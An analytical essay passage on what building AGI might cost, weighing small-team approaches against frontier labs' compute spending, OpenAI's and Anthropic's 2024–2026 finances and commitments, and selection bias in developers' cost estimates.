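In 2025 the Tiny Recursive Model scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 than o3, a model from one of the richest companies in the field. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a score of 3 per cent for o3, which is low enough that ARC Prize treats it as noise. By 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 92.5 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, more than eleven times the Tiny Recursive Model's score. A large company's model, which can also write programs and answer questions, had passed the small networks on the kind of puzzle that suited them best.

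ARC Prize thinks the small networks do well because training turns their parameters directly into a program for the puzzle at hand. The idea is useful, and a researcher can test it for a few hundred dollars. But the system has to train again for each new set of puzzles, so that low cost covers only solving those puzzles, not developing general ability. People also chose the rotations and colour changes, and so decided in advance which differences the network could ignore. Nobody has a similar list for running a business or doing biology. Running costs also don't fall in proportion to the number of parameters, because these networks, as *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, apply the same layers repeatedly and process many transformed versions of each puzzle.

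### Ideas that need a large machine

A cheap experiment on small networks like these may not show how much a method would help at a larger scale. Researchers had assumed that a good method saves roughly the same proportion of compute at every size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and found little sign that the gain depended on scale.

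Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by removing improvements from a small model one at a time. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all of them, including the switch from older networks to the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, the total gain was still less than a hundredfold.

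The rest of the gain seems to appear only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that researchers used for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can look back at any earlier word. To reach a loss that both could achieve easily, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute. To reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to models of 2023, the researchers estimated that the switch to transformers had saved a factor of 352. Learning to balance model size and text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, saved another 3.7:

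gains that depend on scale = 352 × 3.7 = about 1,300

all gains = 1,300 × 2.6 for the rest = about 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the total. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have given a gain of just a factor of 20 over the decade, which is less than the gain from better chips.

If new ideas work this way, a small group gains less from each one and may not recognise its value. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limited compute makes better methods harder to discover as well as harder to use.

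How much this hurts a small project depends on its budget. The researchers extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which now costs about $18,000 in rented chips. A project with $100 million can run thousands of tests at that scale, and it would easily see that the transformer was better, because an eightfold saving was visible even in tiny models. The danger is greater for methods that start to help only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, where one test would use up much or all of the project's money.

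The estimate depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about the size of Sapient's puzzle solver. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Their study also stops in 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

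*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large models but suggests another reason for it. Developers were buying more chips every year, so researchers may have looked for methods that would work well on them. This can be written with T for training compute, A for the quality of methods and C for the resulting capability. The usual assumption is C = A × T, so better methods always help. An extreme alternative is:

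C = min(A, T) × T

With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. The past data fit two explanations for this limit. If it comes from how learning works, a small project cannot escape it. If it comes from what researchers chose to work on, cheap methods may remain undiscovered because few people looked for them.

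Byrnes takes the second view. In a note he added in July 2026, he argues that the idea of a long series of small improvements is true, if at all, only because language models depend on data and compute, and that it would not apply to a brain-like AI. This follows from his premises, but it means that the record of existing methods can't be used as evidence for or against his view.

### Can people replace chips?

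A small project might try to make up for its lack of compute with better thinking. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how far one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely replace missing compute by designing better experiments. If it is near 0, every researcher needs a certain amount of compute, and extra thinking is wasted without it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They combine compute K and labour L into a single quantity of research effort F:

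F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight on compute. The price of computing fell steeply over the period while salaries rose, and the companies bought much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu calculated σ from how strongly the companies responded to the change in prices. They got 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

Another version of the estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models. Those experiments became more expensive over time because the models grew faster than chips got cheaper. In this version, σ was about −0.1. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

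Suppose a small project has as many researchers as a large company but a thousandth of the compute, and γ is one half. The project would produce a third of the company's research effort if σ is 2.58, but only a thousandth if σ is near zero.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the salaries. They also assumed that each company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI that year suggest almost the opposite, with final training runs taking less than a tenth of research compute. Different definitions may explain part of this conflict, but Whitfill and Wu warn that an error in the ratio could badly distort the second result.

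Researchers' guesses fall between the extremes. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers expected to progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If the same held for each further tenfold cut, they would progress at about a fifth of their usual speed with a thousandth of the compute. Few of them have tried working with so much less compute, and they were thinking of methods that already exist.

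Even the pessimistic result is less damaging than it seems for a project like the one Byrnes imagines, because Whitfill and Wu's second version measures experiments against the size of the final model. If a brain-like AI needs only 10²⁴ FLOP, a full-sized experiment costs $1.4 million and a small project can afford dozens. The project would run short of experiments only if it worked on models as large as everyone else's.

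### Research agents

AI agents that write code and run experiments could make research labour much cheaper. If an agent as good as a human researcher needed one chip running all year, it would cost about $17,500, compared with $300,000 for a person. A small project could then run 570 agents for $10 million a year. Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library or a search engine, but many others expect them to do most of the research.

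The agents run on compute too, so a company with $10 billion could run 570,000 of them. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the computing power available to run them. A company with more chips therefore has more labour as well, and a small project loses the one advantage it might have had, a few exceptional people whom rivals could not easily match by spending more.

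More agents bring diminishing returns because they get in each other's way. In Forethought's central estimate, the speed of progress rises with the 0.6 power of research effort. A company with a thousand times as many agents and a thousand times as much compute for experiments would progress faster by a factor of:

1,000^0.6 = about 63

The large laboratory would easily make more progress than a small project taking the same approach, but the small project would make about 16 times as much progress per dollar. If AGI depends on finding one unusual idea, many small groups exploring different ideas could do better than one large laboratory with the same total budget. This is a reason to think that some small group might succeed, but not that any particular one is likely to.

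Extra labour also helps less when experiments are scarce. In a survey cited by Forethought, five researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if a company suddenly had 900 times as much research labour but no more compute. Their guesses ranged from 2 to 20 times faster and averaged about 5. A small project using agents would soon run into the same limit. It would also probably have to rent the best agents from a large company, which can use them first and decide whether to sell access to them.

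### Small teams with large budgets

Several well-known researchers have founded companies to look for new methods. Ilya Sutskever, who argued for more chips at OpenAI in 2017, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It raised $1 billion that September, when it had about ten employees. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, started Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in July 2025. Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, founded AMI Labs to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns from its own experience. Chollet co-founded Ndea to combine neural networks with programs that search for explicit rules. An Ndea researcher led ARC Prize's analysis of the Sapient model.

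Most of these companies have small teams and large budgets. Safe Superintelligence's first billion dollars came to about $100 million per employee, which is roughly the whole budget of a small project. The full billion would pay for about 700 complete runs at the price estimated for human learning. The founders may expect to test a great many ideas, or they may think that even a new method will need far more compute than a brain. They may also have raised that much simply because investors were offering it. Keen's $20 million is closer to what people usually imagine a small group would spend to build AGI, and would pay for about 14 runs if none of it went to salaries.

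## What frontier developers spend in a year, 2024 to 2026

The $1 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised in 2024 would have paid for about 19 days of OpenAI's research and development in 2025. OpenAI does not publish its accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained audited figures for 2024 and 2025 and released them in June 2026 on his site, Where's Your Ed At. Zitron, a harsh critic of the industry, writes that the Financial Times independently verified the documents.

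| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Cost of revenue, mainly running models for customers | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Administration | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| All costs | $12.48 billion | $34 billion |
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |

OpenAI spent two and a half times as much on research and development in 2025 as in 2024, and in both years it spent more on this than it earned from customers. Research and development still fell from 63 to 56 per cent of total costs, mainly because sales and marketing costs grew fivefold. The company's net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025 is a poor guide to its spending because it includes a $41.55 billion charge for revaluing instruments that investors can exchange for shares.

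Denain and Wu's outside estimate is that research compute cost $5 billion in 2024. That leaves $2.8 billion, or 36 per cent of research and development spending, for staff, data and everything else. This share is within the range that Cottier and colleagues found for staff alone, so the estimate looks plausible. Zitron's figures do not include the split between compute and pay in 2024 that would show whether it is right.

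By Denain and Wu's breakdown, final training runs accounted for only about $480 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in research costs, or roughly 10 per cent.

According to the accounts, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025. Zitron thinks this was most likely the cost of training models, which must include experimental and failed runs. If final runs made up the same share as in 2024, they cost about $1 billion, though the share may have changed as OpenAI spent more on reinforcement learning. OpenAI also rented chips from other companies that year, so its research compute probably cost more than it paid Microsoft.

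### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares to the public. The filing covers the company's finances up to June, and an amendment of 2 November added the third quarter. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* gives the revenue and operating losses for 2024 and 2025, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the newest figures. Adding the operating loss to revenue gives the total costs.

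| Anthropic | Revenue | Operating loss | All costs | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | $3.4 billion | not given |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.3 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | $17.0 billion | $8.95 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | $17.5 billion | $9.8 billion |

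The last compute figure is calculated from a reported increase. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, higher than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That implies a total of $18.8 billion, of which $8.95 billion fell in the first half. Anthropic's total costs for the nine months were about $34.5 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's for the whole of 2025.

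Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how much goes to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the minimum for the first half of 2026 by taking the whole compute bill and subtracting the cost of serving customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost:

$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion

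At least 66 per cent of the compute went on training, research and internal use, up from about half the year before. At that rate Anthropic was spending $33 million a day, excluding researchers' pay, enough to use up a small project's whole budget in three days.

"Internal use" includes Anthropic's employees using Claude for their work, and Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. Part of the apparent training spending therefore pays for running finished models. If Anthropic's final runs took 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of the $5.93 billion, the range Denain and Wu found at other companies, they cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in six months. Heavy internal use would lower that share, which makes the cost of the final runs harder to estimate.

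Anthropic's compute became much more expensive in the third quarter of 2026, partly because the company needed more at short notice. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customers wanted more than it had, so it bought $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments. This "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, according to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third.

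Some of the rise in compute spending therefore reflects a higher price rather than more research. The filing also attributes the quarter's operating loss to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, which is unrelated to building models.

### How much of investors' money Anthropic used up

By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion. It still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the filing as quoted by thezvi:

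$141.1 billion − $112.4 billion − $19.3 billion = $9.4 billion

Anthropic used surprisingly little of its investors' money for a company that had spent more than $16 billion on compute alone since the start of 2025, mainly because customers paid for much of its spending. Its revenue from 2023 to June 2026 was $21.3 billion, more than twice the investors' money it used.

Another reason is that other companies bought most of the chips. Anthropic pays for its multi-year contracts as the capacity becomes available, while Amazon, Google and others pay for the data centres in advance. Anthropic also pays its staff partly in shares, which uses no cash, and earns interest on its large unspent balance. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reports that this interest was worth more than $1 billion in the first half of 2026.

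The $9.4 billion figure understates what a newcomer would need to reach the frontier, because it is Anthropic's balance on one date and its deficit had been larger before. According to thezvi, Anthropic's cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so if nothing else changed the balance, the company had used up about $13 billion by the end of 2025. A newcomer needs enough money to survive the lowest point, and cannot know in advance when income from sales will start to exceed spending.

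Anthropic also began selling when frontier models were much cheaper to develop. It took in only $41 million in 2023, but the final training run for a frontier model then cost $40 million to $100 million, depending on how the cost is calculated. A company starting now would have to build a model comparable to those of 2026 before many customers paid for it. If it spent $20 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, and earned nothing for two years, it would use up $40 billion.

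Anthropic may also have needed to raise money that it did not spend. A supplier takes a large risk when it builds a data centre for one tenant, and a tenant with $130 billion in the bank is easier to trust. Two of Anthropic's suppliers are also investors in the company. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Both get some of their money back as rent for computers. A newcomer without such a backer would probably face worse terms.

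A developer could need less than $9.4 billion. That sum paid for products, sales and administration as well as research, and a newcomer in 2026 can study open models and published methods that did not exist when Anthropic started. A developer with a cheaper method might need far less. Still, even after customers had covered most of the costs, the sum is 94 times the limit for a small project.

The share sale took place in November. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Demand exceeded this, and Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83, raising a record $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of this goes to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Six companies that design, make or rent out chips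 (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic held $131.8 billion on 30 September, almost the same as in June. The new money would bring that to about $237 billion, minus whatever it spent in October and November. That would pay for the research described so far many times over, so Anthropic evidently expects the coming years to cost much more.

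### Anthropic's purchase commitments

Between September and November 2026, newspapers reported at least five totals for what Anthropic had promised to pay for compute, ranging from $450 billion to $895 billion. The totals differ mainly because they include different contracts.

The Wall Street Journal's $450 billion figure, quoted by thezvi, covers cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years. The named agreements are worth $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31 billion for Microsoft and up to $86 billion for the smaller companies Nscale and Lambda, for a total of up to $338 billion. Most of the rest is probably a contract worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which would bring the total to $458 billion.

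In September, Reuters had reported a total of at least $518 billion, based on an earlier confidential draft of the filing. About 80 per cent of this could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The draft's total was higher than the Journal's because the two were counted differently.

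"Over $600 billion" appears in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), along with another $150 billion still under negotiation. It fits the $450 billion of cloud agreements plus about $161 billion for leasing equipment from the chip company Broadcom, which makes $611 billion. The public filing, with some larger sums, names seven contracts:

Broadcom 161.2 + SpaceXAI 120.5 + Google 114.5 + Amazon 110 + Microsoft 44.9 + Nscale 44.6 + Lambda 41.3 = $637 billion

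Tom's Hardware adds $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips that would arrive from 2028 to 2031, and about $20 billion for AMD's chips. This brings the total to between $782 billion and $807 billion, which many reports rounded to $800 billion.

On 2 November, Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases signed by 30 September or afterwards. This total includes only part of the earlier $800 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains that the company left out the later Google chips and the AMD chips because neither deal has a fixed dollar amount. By then the Google contract had also grown to about $121 billion, so the seven named contracts came to $644 billion. The remaining $250 billion or so must come from contracts that the first filing did not name or that Anthropic signed later.

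| Total | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $266 billion | Minimum purchases agreed by 30 June 2026 | Equipment leases and later contracts |
| $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements | Apparently the Broadcom leases |
| $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade, from an earlier draft | Later contracts |
| Over $600 billion | Probably cloud agreements and the Broadcom leases | $150 billion still under negotiation |
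| $782–807 billion | Nine named deals, including estimates | Deals that the filing does not describe |
| $895 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, by Anthropic's count | Later Google chips and AMD chips |

Anthropic's commitments total $1.04 trillion to $1.07 trillion, including the deals without a fixed price, but it may never pay some of that. Either side can cancel the SpaceXAI contract with 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. The contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, so Anthropic could leave in mid-2027 after paying a little over $20 billion instead of $120.5 billion. SpaceXAI could also take its chips back. Anthropic owes Amazon and Google their minimum payments even if it uses none of their capacity.

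The payments also stretch over almost twenty years, to 2045. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion within twelve months, which is about its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Unless sales grow, Anthropic would have to pay salaries and all other expenses out of capital. Tom's Hardware calculates that five of the largest contracts alone will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity arrives.

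Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending, which will be easy if sales keep growing exponentially and hard if demand is nearly saturated. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expected one or two more profitable quarters and then losses.

These contracts are weak evidence of what AGI costs, because Anthropic is buying capacity and will decide later how to use it. If two-thirds went to research, as in early 2026, the research share of the $895 billion would be about $600 billion. If Claude sells well, much more of the capacity may go to customers.

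### xAI, the cloud companies and OpenAI's plans

Musk's xAI, which became part of SpaceX in 2026, used up $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025, according to Bloomberg. It built some of the world's largest data centres to train its own models. At full capacity, the contract with Anthropic will bring in $37 billion a year, nearly three times Anthropic's total spending in 2025.

xAI is now renting to a competitor some of the computers that looked like an investment in AGI. Musk's spending is therefore a poor measure of what xAI needs for its models. The investment was also somewhat less risky than it appeared, because chips that one developer cannot use profitably may be worth a great deal to another.

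Spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta presents the same classification problem on a larger scale. Their combined capital expenditure was about $410 billion in 2025, twelve times OpenAI's total costs, and they planned to spend much more in 2026. Most of the money goes into data centres, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of the data centres' computing power is used to develop models.

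Suppose Amazon buys $10 billion of chips and rents them to Anthropic for five years. The purchase appears immediately in Amazon's capital expenditure. The rent appears in Anthropic's commitments when it signs the lease, and in its annual spending as it pays. Adding up all three figures would count the same chips three times.

Google's development spending is especially uncertain because the company also uses its chips for its search engine and rents them to Anthropic. Epoch AI's guess that half of Google's compute goes to its AI laboratory could easily be wrong by tens of billions of dollars a year.

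OpenAI's spending plans have changed. In November 2025, Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. If that total covers 2026 to 2030 and OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, it must spend an average of about $138 billion a year over the other four years. One year at that rate would cost more than ten times the total hardware spending that Sutskever thought in 2017 might be enough for AGI.

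OpenAI's two spending targets cover different periods, and both are forecasts of what it will be able and willing to buy. It has not published a calculation showing that AGI needs either amount. A company can put off a data centre because it cannot raise the money, the power station is late or it expects fewer customers, so the lower target does not measure how much cheaper AGI has become.

### How much of the spending does AGI need?

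A sceptic can accept all these accounts and still argue that AGI would cost less, because a laboratory that wanted only to build AGI could avoid what these companies spend to compete for customers. OpenAI spent $14.8 billion in 2025 on things other than research and development. In early 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, but only 66 cents after marketing and the fees it paid to companies that resell Claude, a difference of about $3 billion in six months.

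Some research has the same purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which cost about 40 per cent less than Opus 5 for a typical task because of lower prices and better efficiency. Customers value that saving, but a developer interested only in building the first AGI could accept one that was expensive to run. Competitors also repeat each other's work. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each test the same idea in secret, their combined spending covers four tests, when a single project would need only one.

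Competition between developers raises costs further. Anthropic could have avoided the most expensive part of its third-quarter compute bill by waiting for the capacity it had already ordered, but its customers might have gone elsewhere. A developer with no rivals could buy chips more slowly, as prices fall.

The developers reply that product sales fund their research. OpenAI covered most of its research bill with new capital in 2025, but Anthropic's sales covered nearly all its costs in 2026. Without products, the developers would have had to raise the whole sum from investors, few of whom would have given so much to a laboratory with nothing to sell. Models that need less computing power also help researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of Claude to write code and carry out experiments.

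Anthropic goes further in its filing. As thezvi reads it, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In the November amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If so, a great deal of compute is already being used for work that researchers would otherwise do, and a laboratory that spent less on it would slow its research as well as its sales. But these are Anthropic's estimates of its own progress, made while it was asking the public for money.

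The accounts support the sceptic on total costs, since 44 per cent of OpenAI's spending in 2025 was not on research. But the rest, $19.18 billion for research and development, is still far beyond the budget of a small project. For $100 million to have been enough, more than 99 per cent of that must have been unnecessary. Removing duplicated experiments and work on cheaper products might reasonably cut the bill by half, or even by nine-tenths, but a nine-tenths cut would still leave $1.9 billion.

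Someone who expects AGI to come from an entirely new method can believe that more than 99 per cent of this spending was unnecessary, because nearly all the experiments would have been on the wrong kind of system. Financial accounts could not refute this, because they record what it costs to improve language models in competition with other rich companies, and they would look the same whether or not a cheaper route existed.

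A developer can save about nine-tenths of the cost by waiting two years, but much of that saving comes from methods that other researchers find through expensive experiments. If everybody waited, chips might still get cheaper, but the methods would improve more slowly.

The table puts the main sums in separate columns. They overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Company and period | Spending | Capital expenditure | Commitments or plans |
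|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $7.8 billion on research and development; $12.5 billion in all | little, because it rented its compute | not given |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $19.2 billion on research and development; $34 billion in all | not given | about $600 billion planned for compute by 2030 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $7.3 billion on compute; $12.7 billion in all | not given | $55 billion in minimum purchases at the end of the year |
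| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion on compute; $34.5 billion in all | not given | $895 billion in purchases and leases |
| xAI, January to September 2025 | $7.8 billion in cash used up | not given separately | not given |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 2025 | AI development not reported separately | about $410 billion | not given |

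## Why developers' beliefs about cost are a biased sample

In 2010 Ben Goertzel asked for $5 million a year to build an artificial toddler, and in 2017 OpenAI's founders decided that AGI would take billions. They all knew far more about AI than most people do, but developers choose small or large projects according to what they already think AGI will cost. Their confidence in an estimate may therefore reflect only how they chose their projects.

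A LessWrong commenter made an early version of this argument in reply to a user who had repeated Yudkowsky's complaint that most people working on AGI have no idea how hard it is. The commenter said this was partly an "observational bias", because researchers who come to understand the problem tend to move to something narrower. That leaves a much smaller group, which includes those who never understood it. The commenter did not think AGI was impossible, and guessed that it would cost $1 billion to $100 billion and take 5 to 20 years.

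### A thousand guesses

The bias can arise even if nobody is foolish. Suppose a thousand equally able researchers each guess what AGI will cost. Their guesses centre on the true cost, and about two-thirds of them fall between a tenth of that cost and ten times it. Everyone who guesses $10 million or less raises $10 million and starts a project.

If the true cost is $10 billion, a founder must have guessed at least a thousand times too low, which is three typical errors. If it is $100 million, one typical error is enough. On a bell curve, this gives:

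true cost $10 billion: 1,000 × 0.0013 = about 1 founder

true cost $100 million: 1,000 × 0.159 = about 159 founders

Whether the true cost is $100 million or $10 billion, every founder sincerely but wrongly believes that $10 million is enough. Asking them for exact figures hardly helps, because a typical founder would guess about $4 million if the true cost were $100 million and about $6 million if it were $10 billion.

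The number of founders is more informative, since it is over a hundred times as large when AGI is cheap as when it is expensive. How informative it is depends on how accurately people can guess the cost. The table repeats the calculation for guesses that are typically off by a factor of 100.

| True cost | Founders, tenfold errors | Founders, hundredfold errors |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 500 | 500 |
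| $100 million | 159 | 309 |
| $1 billion | 23 | 159 |
| $10 billion | 1 | 67 |
| $100 billion | 0 | 23 |

When people's guesses have the larger errors, cutting the cost of AGI from $10 billion to $100 million raises the number of founders less than fivefold. A count of 159 founders could mean either that AGI cost $100 million and people guessed fairly well, or that it cost $1 billion and they guessed badly.

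Researchers also read the same books and copy one another's assumptions. If this makes all their guesses ten times too low, 23 of them become founders instead of one when the true cost is $10 billion, even if their individual errors are still tenfold.

In the example, every low guess is a mistake, but a founder who has found a cheaper method may be right. Suppose AGI costs $10 billion with ordinary methods, and one extra founder has a method that works for $10 million. With tenfold errors, an investor who meets a founder at random has a little less than an even chance of meeting the one with the cheaper method. With hundredfold errors, the chance is 1 in 68. All the founders sound equally sure, so the investor would have to judge the method.

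### Believers in scale

Large laboratories attract a biased group too. Suppose the true cost is $100 million and only people who guess at least $10 billion want to work at a large laboratory. With tenfold errors, 23 people in a thousand guess that high. If 100,000 people in the world have the right skills, that makes 2,300 applicants, more than twice DeepMind's staff in 2019. The laboratory's experts would all believe that AGI costs at least $10 billion, and their estimates would all be too high by a factor of at least 100. In practice, high salaries also attract people with no strong view about cost, so the real bias is probably weaker.

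*Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of forecasts, says the leaders of AI companies are "obviously selected to be bullish on AI" and want to raise money. It still takes their views seriously because they know the most about the next generation of models and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. Their knowledge and track record are a good reason to trust them about what their own methods will do next, but a weaker reason to trust them about methods they have never tried.

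Companies that raise billions have to explain why they need the money, and a high stated cost may also discourage rivals. At an event in Delhi in June 2023, an investor asked Sam Altman whether a few clever engineers with $10 million could build something substantial in AI. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at training large general models, but added that it was their job to try anyway. His claim was about competing with OpenAI rather than building AGI, and his company would benefit if people believed it. DeepSeek did compete eighteen months later, but its chips and earlier research had cost far more than $10 million.

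Altman gave Stanford students a much wider range of figures the following year. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman doesn’t care how much AGI will cost*, quotes him as saying he did not care whether OpenAI used up $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills. "We're making AGI," he said. "It's going to be expensive." The largest figure is a hundred times the smallest, so the range is better evidence of his willingness to spend than of what AGI needs. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 did reach about $50 billion, which shows he could find the money.

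Fundraising can also push estimates down. A founder whose likely donors can give $10 million has a reason to say $10 million is enough, and Musk feared in 2017 that a $10 billion figure would frighten donors away. People on both sides of the dispute may therefore name sums that their funders could provide.

### What AGI researchers thought about money in 2009

If the selection argument is right, people who work on AGI with little funding should tend to think that funding matters little. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a relevant survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on AGI held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and six led research at independent AI organisations or information technology companies. All but four were doing AI research.

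The survey asked when AI would reach four milestones, such as passing for human in conversation or doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and how those dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that most respondents moved their dates by only a few years. It also notes that some of the forms said $1 billion because of a typing error.

Many respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers. Several expected massive funding to slow the work down, because scholars would turn to administration and making money. Another feared it would suppress dissenting views. Some pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded failure, and several preferred modest grants for many groups with different approaches. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011),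 adds that respondents were especially sceptical of funding concentrated on relatively few approaches.

Goertzel and colleagues argue that these doubts were very likely sincere, since the respondents would have gained most from the money. They probably were, but every founder in the worked example is sincere too. A researcher who believed that AGI needed $100 billion a year had little reason to spend a career in a field that received a tiny fraction of that. The money might also have brought in thousands of competitors, so opposing it may not have gone against the respondents' interests.

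The respondents also did not agree on a method when they judged what money could do. None of the specific methods in the survey, including neural networks, had strong support from more than a few of them. Later developers had a method that improved predictably with more computing power, so the respondents could have been wrong about what large budgets would achieve even if they were right about the research they knew.

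One respondent gave sums in an April 2010 blog post, also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* He thought the right people could build AGI in ten years for well under $500 million, not counting what others would spend on electronics and ordinary AI in the meantime. But he did not think a government could tell who the right people were, so he estimated that it would need $2 billion to $4 billion to be almost certain of success. It would start many teams on $10 million to $30 million each and gradually move the money to those with the best results. In his estimate, most of the cost comes from not knowing which team to back. Even an optimist in this group was thinking of far more than $100 million in total.

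Not everyone interested in AGI expected a small group to build it first. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked conference participants what kind of organisation would do so. They most often named industry, academia and the military, and generally gave small groups a lower chance. These respondents were also self-selected, because they had chosen to attend the conference, but they did not have to be running an AGI project.

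### Dates as a test

Researchers have collected many more predictions of when AGI will arrive than of what it will cost. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, compared predictions that different groups had made since 2000. The median date among AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than among other AI researchers. About 85 per cent of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher.

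The sample is very small. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts 13 statements by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers in the same collection, so the 85 per cent is probably 11 people out of 13. Every founder in the worked example is more optimistic than the median researcher, but if two of the 13 AGI researchers were not, belief influences who works on AGI without determining it.

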